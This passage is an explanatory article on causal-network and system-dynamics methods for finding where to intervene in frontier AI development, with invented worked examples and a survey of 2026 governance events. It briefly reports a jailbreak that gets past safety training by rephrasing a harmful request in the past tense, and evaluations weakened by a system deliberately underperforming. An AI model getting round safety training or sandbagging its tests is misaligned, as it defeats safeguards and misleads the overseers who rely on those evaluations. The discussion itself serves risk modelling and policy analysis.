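# Indirect intervention points in causal models of AI development

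## Why people look for indirect ways to influence AI development

An indirect intervention point in AI development is an earlier cause that somebody can change on purpose, in the hope of changing what the most capable AI systems eventually do or when they arrive. Candidates include the supply of specialised chips, where researchers choose to work, and the tests that regulators and peers expect a company to run before it releases a model. People analyse these points with methods from the study of causal networks and from system dynamics, a way of modelling how quantities build up and affect each other. They apply these methods to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, released or not. No government or company can set the final outcome, but several can change things that affect it, although it is hard to know which of those things matter and by how much.

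### The chain from inputs to outcomes

The causal chain starts with money, which buys compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems) and pays the researchers who supply the ideas. These inputs lead to training, then to capability (what a system can do), deployment and finally outcomes in the world. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) groups the drivers of progress into compute, algorithms and data. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year, so the same performance takes that much less compute. Multiplying the growth rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency shows that "effective" training compute has grown roughly 10 to 30 times a year.

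Different policies affect different stages of AI development. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, which takes less compute but more human labour. Engineers connect the model to tools and filters, and the company deploys it to customers or to its own staff. Pre-training is sensitive to rules about access to chips and data, as Bengio and colleagues note, whereas data labelling and some kinds of fine-tuning respond more to wages and to rules on hiring contractors abroad.

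A capable AI system has little effect until people use it, and how long that takes varies a lot. Coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and physician training. Once a system is in use, its effects depend partly on things outside the AI industry, such as whether a doctor checks the system's answer or whether a software maker has patched the flaw that an attacker's AI found.

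The causal chain also contains a feedback loop, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still chose the research priorities, and the company expected bottlenecks elsewhere to keep overall progress from rising as fast as the volume of code and experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Even a partial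 feedback loop matters for anyone choosing where to intervene, because a change in capability today also changes the speed of later research.

### Variables, causes and warning signs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For example, "chip supply → compute → capability → deployment → outcomes" is a small causal graph. An upstream variable affects outcomes through at least one intermediate step, as chip supply does here. An intervention point is any variable, or link between two variables, that some actor can change on purpose. Its leverage is how much a feasible amount of effort there changes the outcome.

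The arrows in a causal model are easy to get wrong. Suppose AI companies with larger safety staffs also tend to have more capable models. Perhaps neither affects the other, and investors' money pays for both. Investment is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither acts on the other. In that case, hiring more safety staff would not change capability.

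A stock is a quantity that builds up or shrinks over time, such as the chips installed in data centres. Deliveries add to this stock and retirements reduce it, so a ban on deliveries leaves every existing chip running, and total compute falls only as old chips are retired. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start. When better AI speeds up AI research, the loop is reinforcing, which means it amplifies a change. A balancing loop dampens a change. For example, when companies bid for scarce chips, the price rises until each company buys fewer.

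Early warning signs are easy to mistake for upstream variables because both come before the outcome and help to predict it. They differ in what happens when somebody changes them directly. Cutting a developer's compute will probably make its next model weaker, but training a model to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous skills lowers its score and may leave the skills intact. A warning sign can also stay the same while the danger changes. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

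A test score can become a cause when a decision depends on it. If a company refuses to release any model that scores above a threshold, that rule makes the score affect deployment. The rule is therefore an intervention point, but it works only as well as the score measures the skill being tested.

### Whether anyone could control the outcome directly

Many people in AI governance think it is infeasible to skip the upstream variables and control the outcome directly, by deciding which systems may exist and making sure that those systems do no serious harm. Part of the reason is technical. Developers cannot yet reliably train a model to behave as they intend, or explain why it produced a particular output, so they would not know how to comply with a law that simply ordered them to build harmless systems. Testers also cannot look for failures that nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues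 cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

Secrecy also makes AI development hard to influence directly. Companies keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up and the results of internal tests. Their best internal systems are also more capable than the ones outsiders can examine. Competition discourages delay, because a firm that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and governments have similar worries about each other. About 65% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China, so no single government has authority over the whole frontier. Legislation typically takes years to write and put into effect, while the best systems improve from month to month.

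Events in 2026 weakened part of this argument. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for government agencies to examine a new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The scheme stopped short of formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About ten days later the administration went well beyond it with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic complied by taking both offline, just days after unveiling them, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore one of them, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its own new model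 to customers the administration had approved. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, under a framework that the administration had still not published.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let officials intervene earlier in development, by making companies stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs they use. A fourth proposal, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require permits for work on "advanced" AI and set prison sentences of 20 years for the worst offenders, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

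The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI development to end in catastrophe by default, makes the most thorough case for direct limits. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to halt frontier AI work on demand, and eventually to use it in an internationally coordinated halt. They think even people who doubt their forecast should want the capacity to stop.

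One objection to a ban is that it would have to define what it forbids. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises this problem for proposals to pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. It is unclear whether a pause would cover an engineer using a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline, or an agent that ran the experiments and picked the best result. Agents already do a good share of research tasks, so a rule would have to permit some ordinary work and forbid the rest.

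The June episode shows that a government can stop the release of a named model within days if the developer is within its reach, so it is no longer true that direct control is impossible. But release comes late in the chain. Blocking it does not remove the model, does not by itself keep the developer from using the model in-house to build the next one, and does nothing about a rival abroad. Limits on training would act earlier in the chain, but they would need to be enforced. Barnett and Scher would enforce them largely through control over specialised chips and security around the models, and they list what other levers exist as an open question. So even the most direct proposal works through upstream variables, and its supporters need to know which of those variables they can use to influence development.

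### Intermediate goals and five tests for a lever

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the phrase "intermediate goals" for targets in the middle of the causal chain. He wanted goals that, once achieved, would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from AI powerful enough to transform society. Such goals were hard to find. In 2021, after hundreds of hours of discussion with other long-standing members of the field, Muehlhauser wrote that they agreed on very little. They disagreed about which goals would do more good than harm, and even about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. His team therefore put much of its money into training people and into research that might clarify which goals to pursue. It funded only the few specific goals that it thought clearly worthwhile, such as some research on making AI systems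 do what their designers want.

Researchers have since asked experts to rank candidate goals and have simulated proposals to slow AI development, so there is now more evidence. Muehlhauser's difficulty remains, because it is still hard to predict whether reaching a goal would help or harm, as well as how large the effect would be. People could work for years to reach a goal and then find that they had made things worse.

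Five questions help in judging any candidate lever:

- How large is its effect on the outcome, and in which direction? If the largest training runs stopped growing tomorrow, better algorithms would still raise effective compute by up to two to six times a year, against 10 to 30 times now.
- How far can a given actor move it? A charitable funder can pay for more safety researchers, but it cannot noticeably change the world's output of chips.
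- What offsetting responses will follow, meaning reactions by developers, rivals or markets that undo part of the effect? Some rules apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, and developers can now gain capability by spending more compute when the model answers instead.
- What are the side effects? Government review of new models could gather sensitive technical details in federal systems and so make those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service warned.
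- Does it work in time? Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in December 2026 they would arrive in June 2028, three months after the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher.

The first three answers combine roughly by multiplication. Suppose moving the lever one unit changes the outcome by *e*, an actor can move it *m* units, and other people's responses undo a fraction *o* of the effect. The net effect is then about *e* × *m* × (1 − *o*).

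Some invented numbers show how a strong lever can have a small effect. Suppose that halving a developer's chip supply would delay its next model by a year, but the available policy can cut the supply by only a tenth, and the developer recovers half of the loss through better software. If the delay is proportional to the cut, the policy would delay the model by a fifth of a year without the software improvements and by about five weeks with them. Real effects are seldom so proportional, and *o* can be greater than 1. A developer that responds to a chip shortage by finding much more efficient methods, and keeps them when the shortage ends, may finish ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

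## How causal networks identify where to intervene

Observed data seldom show directly how much leverage a variable has. If companies that test their models thoroughly have fewer accidents, the tests may be preventing accidents, or a confounder such as pressure to rush may be both reducing testing and causing accidents. A Bayesian network can separate the two explanations if its assumptions hold. It is a causal graph without loops in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes (its "parents").

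### A small network with invented numbers

Imagine a group of developers, each about to release a new model. All the numbers in this example are invented. Race pressure (R), the pressure to release before a rival does, is high for a developer with probability 0.5 and low otherwise. A developer adopts thorough testing (T) with probability 0.8 if race pressure is low and 0.2 if it is high. The probability that the release leads to serious harm (H) depends on both:

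| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Low race pressure | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| High race pressure | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The graph has three arrows: R → T, R → H and T → H. Testing lowers the probability of harm by 0.05 at either level of pressure. High pressure raises it by 0.20 whether or not the developer tests, perhaps because rushed companies also skimp on security.

Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of events. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states the general rule, known as a factorisation:

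P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the values of the variables, paᵢ are the values of variable i's parents, and ∏ means "multiply over all the variables". In the example, the rule becomes P(R, T, H) = P(R) × P(T | R) × P(H | R, T). The probability of high pressure, no testing and harm is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.12. Adding the probabilities of the other three combinations that end in harm (0.025, 0.02 and 0.01) gives a total probability of harm of 0.175.

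The factorisation saves no work with only three variables, all connected, but it saves a lot in larger networks. A chain of ten yes/no variables, each affecting only the next, needs 19 numbers, whereas a table of every combination would need 1,023. The saving comes from the arrows the modeller leaves out, and these omissions are also the strongest claims in the graph. Leaving out an arrow rules out any direct effect, whereas including one allows for an effect of any size, including zero, as Pearl points out.

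### Observing a test and imposing one

An analyst who had records of thousands of these releases, but knew nothing about race pressure, would find that harm followed 26% of the untested releases and 9% of the tested ones. This mostly compares developers under high pressure with developers under low pressure, because 80% of the untested releases come from the high-pressure group and 80% of the tested ones come from the low-pressure group. Without knowing this, the analyst could attribute the whole difference to testing and conclude that it prevents about two thirds of the harm.

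In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) give the example that cutting ice cream sales would not reduce crime, even if sales and crime rise and fall together. Ordinary probability notation cannot express this difference between observing a value and setting it.

The do-operator supplies the notation. P(H | T = tested) is the probability of harm among developers that happened to test, while P(H | do(T = tested)) is the probability of harm if somebody made every developer test. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, represents an intervention by removing the mechanism that normally determines a variable and putting a fixed value in its place. On the graph, this means cutting every arrow that points into the variable. In the factorisation, it means deleting that variable's own term:

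P(all other variables | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every variable except X, with X = x wherever X is a parent

In the example, a rule that made everyone test would cut the arrow R → T. Race pressure would no longer influence who tests, though it would still influence harm. The probability of harm would then be the sum of P(R) × P(H | R, tested) over the two levels of pressure, which is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15. Preventing all testing would instead give 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. Testing therefore cuts the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.15. The analyst saw a larger gap, from 0.26 to 0.09, and about 70% of it came from race pressure.

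No one had to run an experiment to get this answer. It came from observed frequencies, by a calculation called back-door adjustment:

P(h | do(x)) = Σ_z P(h | x, z) × P(z)

Back-door adjustment takes the probability of harm within each group *z*, then averages these probabilities, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. The groups must satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that none of the variables defining them is an effect of X, and that together these variables block every path between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow into X. Here the only such path is T ← R → H, so grouping developers by race pressure is enough.

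Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. If testing works partly by delaying releases until engineers have fixed the flaws, comparing only developers with equal delays would hide some of the benefit of testing. Selecting cases by a shared effect can also create a correlation between unrelated causes. In Pearl's example, two coins are flipped independently. Once we know that at least one landed tails, learning that the first landed heads reveals that the second landed tails. Similarly, if poor testing and intense rivalry both draw investigators' attention, a study of only companies under investigation could find a misleading correlation between the two.

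Adjusting for race pressure requires data on it, and race pressure is harder to measure than whether a company ran some tests. Other measurements can sometimes replace a missing one. Pearl describes farmers who use last year's worm population, which nobody counted, to decide whether to fumigate their soil. Researchers can still calculate fumigation's effect on oat yields if they count the worms before treatment, after it and at the end of the season, and if the causal arrows they assume are right.

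Another method, the front-door criterion, uses a variable that lies between the cause and the outcome. For example, researchers could use the number of flaws fixed before release if testing affected harm only through that number. Race pressure would also have to affect that number only through testing. That seems unlikely, since a rushed company would probably fix fewer of the flaws its tests found.

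### Comparing levers

About half of the developers in the example already test, so the baseline for any new policy is 0.175. A rule that everyone must test would bring the probability of harm down to 0.15, which is half the improvement that a comparison of universal testing with no testing would suggest. The network gives the effect of changing race pressure as well:

| Change | Probability of harm | Reduction from baseline |
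|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0 |
| Every developer tests | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| Race pressure is always low | 0.060 | 0.115 |
| Probability of high race pressure falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.152 | 0.023 |

Removing race pressure does more than four times as much good as universal testing. This is partly because developers under less pressure also test more, so the change works through two paths. But nobody knows how to remove race pressure entirely. If the best available policy only lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.4, universal testing does slightly more good.

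The reversal occurs because the reduction in harm equals a variable's effect on harm multiplied by how far the intervention moves that variable. Lowering the probability of high race pressure from 1 to 0 would reduce harm by 0.23, and the policy lowers it by 0.1, which gives 0.023. Raising the share of developers that test from 0 to 1 would reduce harm by only 0.05, but the rule raises it by 0.5, which gives 0.025. The race-pressure policy would have to lower the probability to about 0.39 to match the testing rule. Modest errors in the tables would erase a gap this small, so a sensible adviser would treat the two as tied and compare their cost and speed.

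Working backwards from accidents would overstate the benefit of compulsory tests. In the example, 74% of the harmful releases were untested, but compulsory tests would prevent only a seventh of the harm, because most of those releases also came from developers under high pressure and would have remained risky.

Larger networks have too many variables to check every combination by hand, so modellers use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time and recording how far the result moves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing this with the root nodes, the variables that have no parents, to find "key levers". This is useful, but it measures only the size of each variable's effect. It would also miss testing in the example above, where race pressure is the only root node. To find levers in the middle of a network, the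 modeller has to apply the do-operator to the variables there, or add each policy to the graph as a new root.

### Decisions and the value of information

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005, first appeared in 1980) presented it as a description of a decision that people could understand and computers could process. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision-maker will know when choosing. A handbook appendix, also called *Influence Diagrams*, lists three rules: the diagram has no loops, it has a single measure of value, and the decision-maker does not forget what happened earlier. An algorithm in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* finds the best policy directly from the diagram, without a separate decision tree.

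Suppose a funder in the invented example can afford one of two programmes. One would get every developer to test, which would lower the probability of harm from 0.175 to 0.15. The other would campaign for an agreement between rivals, with a 30% chance of success. If the campaign succeeds, the probability of high race pressure falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the probability of harm falls to 0.106. If it fails, the probability of harm stays at 0.175. The expected probability of harm with the campaign is 0.3 × 0.106 + 0.7 × 0.175, or about 0.154, so the funder should narrowly prefer testing.

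Now suppose a perfectly reliable study could reveal in advance whether the campaign would succeed. The funder would pay for the campaign if the study predicted success and for testing if it predicted failure, so the expected probability of harm would be 0.3 × 0.106 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.137. The value of information is the difference between this probability and the probability of harm under the best choice without the study, roughly 0.013. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the study would be worth about $130 million.

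If a successful campaign could lower race pressure only to 0.4, the same study would be worth nothing. Harm would still be at 0.152 after a success, so the funder would choose testing whatever the study found. Information has value only when it could change a decision, however uncertain people are about the answer.

Decision analysts also calculate the value of control, which is what it would be worth to set a variable directly. If the funder paid for universal testing, guaranteeing low race pressure as well would reduce the probability of harm from 0.15 to 0.05. Any campaign against race pressure could therefore reduce that probability by at most 0.10 beyond what testing achieves, which helps the funder decide whether to consider such campaigns further.

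Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply similar reasoning to research on AI risk. They favor experiments that could most change the estimated risk. To find them, they suggest looking for the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimate, or the one where disagreement between experts matters most. Neither method shows where to intervene, because an input can be very uncertain and also impossible to change.

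### Two proposals for modelling AI risk

Using a causal network in practice requires actual numbers, and most of those numbers do not exist yet for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the obstacles. The paper compares two proposals, one based on scenarios and one on thresholds. Its three lead authors include people who wrote each proposal, so the comparison is an insider account, though a fairly frank one.

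The scenario-based proposal, by Murray and colleagues, starts with a specific kind of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, standard lists give 560 combinations, from which the modellers choose a representative few. To estimate annual damage, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every step succeeds and the damage from a success. They do this first without AI and then with it. To connect AI capability to risk, they ask experts questions such as "if this were the hardest coding task a model could do, how likely is it that a criminal group using the model could develop this malware?" A computer then samples repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage.

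*Toward Risk Thresholds*, a Berkeley proposal for setting thresholds, starts from a statement about which risks would be intolerable. Jackson and colleagues break the statement into measurable variables, such as how convincing AI-written phishing messages are and how well filters catch them, and connect these in a Bayesian network. The final node represents the risk itself, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. When a new model or incident changes the evidence, the network updates the probability of each state, and a high enough probability of "intolerable" could trigger a pause or an audit.

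Both proposals use a Bayesian network, which the scenario-based one uses to combine its steps. They differ mainly in purpose. According to the workshop paper, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires a network that is accurate near that threshold, while choosing between mitigations requires one that captures the paths through which they work. Finding intervention points requires the second kind. The worked examples in both proposals also start fairly late in the causal chain, with what a model can do and who might misuse it, so someone would have to extend them far upstream to compare chip supply with testing rules.

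#### Getting the numbers

Experts who understand both AI and a particular danger are scarce. Murray and colleagues have them make estimates privately, then discuss and revise their answers, which can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers used language models in the role of experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

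The simulated experts gave consistent answers, and their estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups, but this doesn't show which group was right. Workshop participants also worried about circularity, because the systems estimating the risk are closely related to those that pose it. Several still wanted to test the approach further, since there is no other cheap way to get thousands of estimates. Professional forecasters could also provide estimates, but nobody has shown that their skill extends to questions this technical.

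Benchmarks do not solve the problem, because they measure whether a capability exists, not how often people will use it to do harm. They also stop being informative once models solve nearly every task. No benchmark exists for race pressure.

#### Scaling up

A yes/no variable with three yes/no parents needs eight probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. The number of possible correlations between inputs also grows, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 pairs with ten. Most current causal models avoid this difficulty by treating inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

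Treating the steps of an attack as independent can make its chance of success look much too low. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, independence implies about a 3% chance of completing all five. If a single underlying skill determines success at every step, the chance is 50%. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. But they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, even though easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

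Workshop participants doubted that complicated networks were worth building with the data available, because the extra precision would be based on guesses. Several simple models may be more useful than one elaborate model. If the simple models disagree about the size of the damage but all rank intervention A above B and B above C, a funder can act on the ranking. Such a ranking could help identify intervention points, but it would have to account for movability, which a model of attacks does not include.

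#### Checking the answers

Modellers can't check a model of AI catastrophes against decades of past events, as engineers can with flood damage, and waiting for enough catastrophes would defeat the purpose of preventing them. The workshop therefore suggested only partial checks. Modellers can see whether the variables keep the same ranking by importance when different experts supply the numbers. They can also test single links, for instance with a randomised trial that measures how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

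Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch gross mistakes on familiar subjects. However, the test involved only one expert and used pre-AI estimates, which can be compared with a historical record.

### What the method assumes

If the graph is wrong, the answer will be wrong even with perfect numbers. The most familiar mistake is omitting a common cause. An analyst who left race pressure out of the example would draw a single arrow from testing to harm and report an effect of 0.17 instead of 0.05. A larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. Pearl stresses that observational data cannot confirm a causal assumption on its own. Data can still contradict a whole graph, because its missing arrows often imply that certain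 variables should be unrelated once others are known.

Measurement errors can also be common causes. Murray and colleagues give the example of evaluations that understate what AI systems can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. Every risk model that relied on those evaluations would then produce estimates that are too low. They expect that this possibility would matter more than any other input if modellers represented it explicitly.

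The do-operator also assumes that an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. Making everyone test cuts the arrow into testing, but the calculation reuses the old table for harm, which describes developers that mostly chose to test. Developers that test because the law requires it may do so with less care. If compulsory testing became perfunctory everywhere and each test did half as much good, the probability of harm would be 0.5 × 0.075 + 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.175, and the rule would have no benefit.

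Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, thinks this kind of response is normal. Companies redesign products to fall outside a regulated category, move work to other countries or pass risk on to their customers, so compliance rises while the harm occurs elsewhere. In Paz's view, better risk scores cannot fix this, because the rule becomes part of the system. Paz argues from general complex systems theory and does not measure how often such displacement happens in AI. Paz wants regulators to use causal models together with simulations of how companies will adapt.

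A modeller can answer part of the objection by adding the response to the graph as an arrow from the legal requirement to the quality of testing. The mechanisms may then be stable again. But somebody has to anticipate the response and estimate its size, and there may be little evidence on either until the law is in force.

A Bayesian network cannot contain a loop within a single time step, because its factorisation needs an order in which causes come before effects. Yet loops are common in AI development. If one developer takes longer to test, its rivals may feel less pressure and therefore test more as well.

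The usual solution is to unroll the loop over time, with a separate copy of each variable for every month. Testing in January affects race pressure in February, which affects testing and harm in February, and so on. No arrow points backwards, so the factorisation works again. Race pressure now needs a new table, P(Rₜ | Rₜ₋₁, Tₜ₋₁), which gives the probability of high pressure this month for each combination of last month's pressure and testing.

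Unrolling the example over two years in monthly steps turns three variables into 72. If the same tables apply every month, the modeller needs 11 numbers, but it is a strong assumption that nothing about the AI industry will change in two years. If the tables can differ from month to month, the modeller needs 237. When rivals react within days, a monthly model puts the loop back inside a single step. A daily model can avoid this, but it has about 30 times as many copies of each variable. Slow reactions need arrows that skip several months, which makes the tables larger.

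Jackson and colleagues consider time-indexed networks feasible but warn that they greatly increase the number of inputs and the uncertainty. One alternative is to keep a static network and revise it after each important change, such as the release of a much more capable model. Another is agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual attackers, defenders or companies reacting to each other. Workshop participants doubted that the people who build risk models and run AI evaluations had the resources to keep up with new risks.

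## How system dynamics identifies where to intervene, and how the two approaches differ

System dynamics focuses on feedback loops and delays, which are awkward to represent in a Bayesian network. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed it in the 1950s after investigating why employment at some General Electric factories kept rising and falling. He traced the swings to the company's own hiring and ordering rules. A system dynamics model is a set of equations for how fast each quantity changes. A computer applies them repeatedly in small time steps, and modellers look for the interventions that would most alter the resulting path.

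### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock can change only through its flows:

rate of change of a stock = inflow − outflow

Suppose data centres hold 10 million AI chips, 4 million more arrive each year, and 20% of the stock retires each year. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) The stock is growing by 4 − 2 = 2 million chips a year. Halving deliveries would only bring them level with retirements, so the stock would stay at 10 million. Even a complete ban on deliveries would take more than three years to halve the stock.

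Retirements form a balancing loop, because a larger stock loses more chips each year. If deliveries continued at 4 million a year, the stock would stop growing at 20 million.

Some delays are physical, such as the months between ordering a chip and switching it on. Others affect information. Modellers often assume that a perceived value P moves towards the true value X at a rate of (X − P)/T, where T is the adjustment time. After a sudden jump in X, P covers 63% of the distance in time T and 95% in 3T. If X keeps growing, P stays below it. A regulator with an adjustment time of one year, watching a risk that doubles every year, would always perceive about 59% of it.

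*Engineering a Safer World* is an essay on losing control of AI, named after a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It divides any controller's job into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, each of which takes time. A regulator may hear of an incident within a day but lack the staff to analyse it. Leveson gives another example of delay: standards can take years to develop, so they may lag behind the technology.

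### From a diagram to a simulation

Modellers usually begin with a causal loop diagram, in which each arrow is marked plus if the two variables move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. For example, more capable AI may cause more incidents (+), incidents may lead to stricter regulation (+), and regulation may slow the growth of capability (−). This loop is balancing because it has an odd number of minus signs. If better AI also speeds up AI research, capability is part of a reinforcing loop as well, and the diagram does not show which loop will have the stronger effect.

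To find out, somebody has to turn the diagram into equations. That means deciding which variables are stocks, choosing a unit for each (even for something like "strictness of regulation"), writing a formula for every flow, and supplying starting values and delays. *Human-guided, AI-accelerated system dynamics via pipeline algebra* (2025), a dissertation on automating parts of this work, attributes the method's low adoption to the labour and specialised skill it requires.

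Some researchers have tried to do without the equations by treating the diagram as a network and ranking its variables by centrality, a measure of how well connected each one is. In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023) counted 29 papers that did this, 22 of them from 2021 or later. Some of those papers based policy recommendations on the rankings.

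Crielaard and colleagues tested centrality rankings on a diagram about body weight, which they redrew in four other defensible ways. The rankings changed from version to version under three of the four measures they tried, although one of the new versions would have led to exactly the same equations as the original. Adding a few intermediate steps was enough to make individual body mass index look like a better target than the social norm about weight, and those two targets call for very different policies. Centrality measures also don't account for the diagram's plus and minus signs, so they can't show whether to increase or decrease a variable. A well-connected variable in a diagram of AI development is therefore not necessarily a good place to intervene.

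### When a response can stop runaway growth

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a small model that can show what the equations add. The team made it at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do research on AI risk. In the model, a "capacity" feeds its own growth, and a "limiter" grows in response to the gap between the two. The equations below are a reconstruction that produces the result the team describes in words.

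Let C be capacity and L the limiter, measured on the same scale:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

Here *a* is the rate at which unrestrained capacity produces more capacity, and *b* is the rate at which the gap turns into restraint. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate of change of the gap, G = C − L:

dG/dt = (a − b)G

The gap therefore grows or shrinks exponentially at rate a − b. Adding up the growth in capacity over time gives

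C(t) = C₀ + aG₀ × (e^((a − b)t) − 1) / (a − b)

where C₀ and G₀ are the starting values. If a and b are equal, this becomes C₀ + aG₀t. With C₀ = 1, no limiter at the start and a = 0.5 a year, the three cases look like this:

| b (per year) | b/a | Capacity after 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 23.4 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.0 | Grows linearly |
| 1 | 2 | 1.99 | Levels off at 2 |

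When b is larger than a, capacity levels off at C₀ + G₀/(b/a − 1). A larger starting gap raises this ceiling, but only the ratio b/a determines whether capacity levels off or explodes.

The model so far assumes an instant response. Now suppose that the limiter responds to the gap as it was τ years ago:

dG/dt = aG(t) − bG(t − τ)

A late response can overcorrect, which makes the gap swing between positive and negative. To find the longest delay at which the swings still die away, look for a swing of constant size by substituting G = e^(iωt), where ω is its frequency. This gives cos(ωτ) = a/b and ω = √(b² − a²). So the system settles down only if b is larger than a and

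τ < arccos(a/b) / √(b² − a²)

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the limit is about 1.21 years. If the delay is one year and the limiter starts at zero, capacity overshoots to about 2.6 before settling at 2. If the delay is two years, capacity reaches about 5.8 and the swings keep growing. They eventually take capacity below zero, which is impossible, so the model no longer applies by then.

Three levers that all seem to "strengthen governance" therefore have different effects:

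| Change | Final capacity, if the system settles | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0.5, b = 1) | 2 | 1.21 years |
| Double the response (b = 2) | 1.33 | 0.68 years |
| Halve the growth rate (a = 0.25) | 1.33 | 1.36 years |
| Shorten the delay | 2 | 1.21 years |

Doubling the response and halving growth lead to the same final capacity. But if the delay is one year, doubling the response would make a stable system unstable, because a regulator acting forcefully on year-old information overcorrects. Halving growth makes the same delay less dangerous. Shortening the delay doesn't change the final capacity, but it reduces the overshoot and makes a stronger response safe.

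The exact limit on the delay depends on how the equations are reconstructed, but the general pattern is familiar from control engineering. WillPetillo and colleagues also emphasise delay. They suggest that transparency laws that look too mild to matter may be important if they help governments respond sooner to future incidents.

### Meadows's ranking of leverage points

Donella Meadows, a system dynamics modeller and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, gave a general answer to where to intervene in her 1997 essay *Places to Intervene in a System*. She retells a favourite story of Jay Forrester's, that when he analysed a company and found a leverage point, people there often already knew about it and were working hard to push it in the wrong direction.

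Meadows ranked nine kinds of leverage point in 1997 and twelve in a revised version two years later. David Abson and colleagues have since sorted the twelve into four groups, shown here from weakest to strongest:

| Group | Meadows's entries, weakest first | A possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Numbers such as taxes and standards; the size of buffers; the physical layout of stocks and flows | The amount of training compute above which a rule applies |
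| Feedbacks | The length of delays; the strength of balancing loops; the gain of reinforcing loops | How soon a regulator hears about an incident |
| Design | Who gets information; the rules; the power to change the system's own structure | Whether companies must publish their test results |
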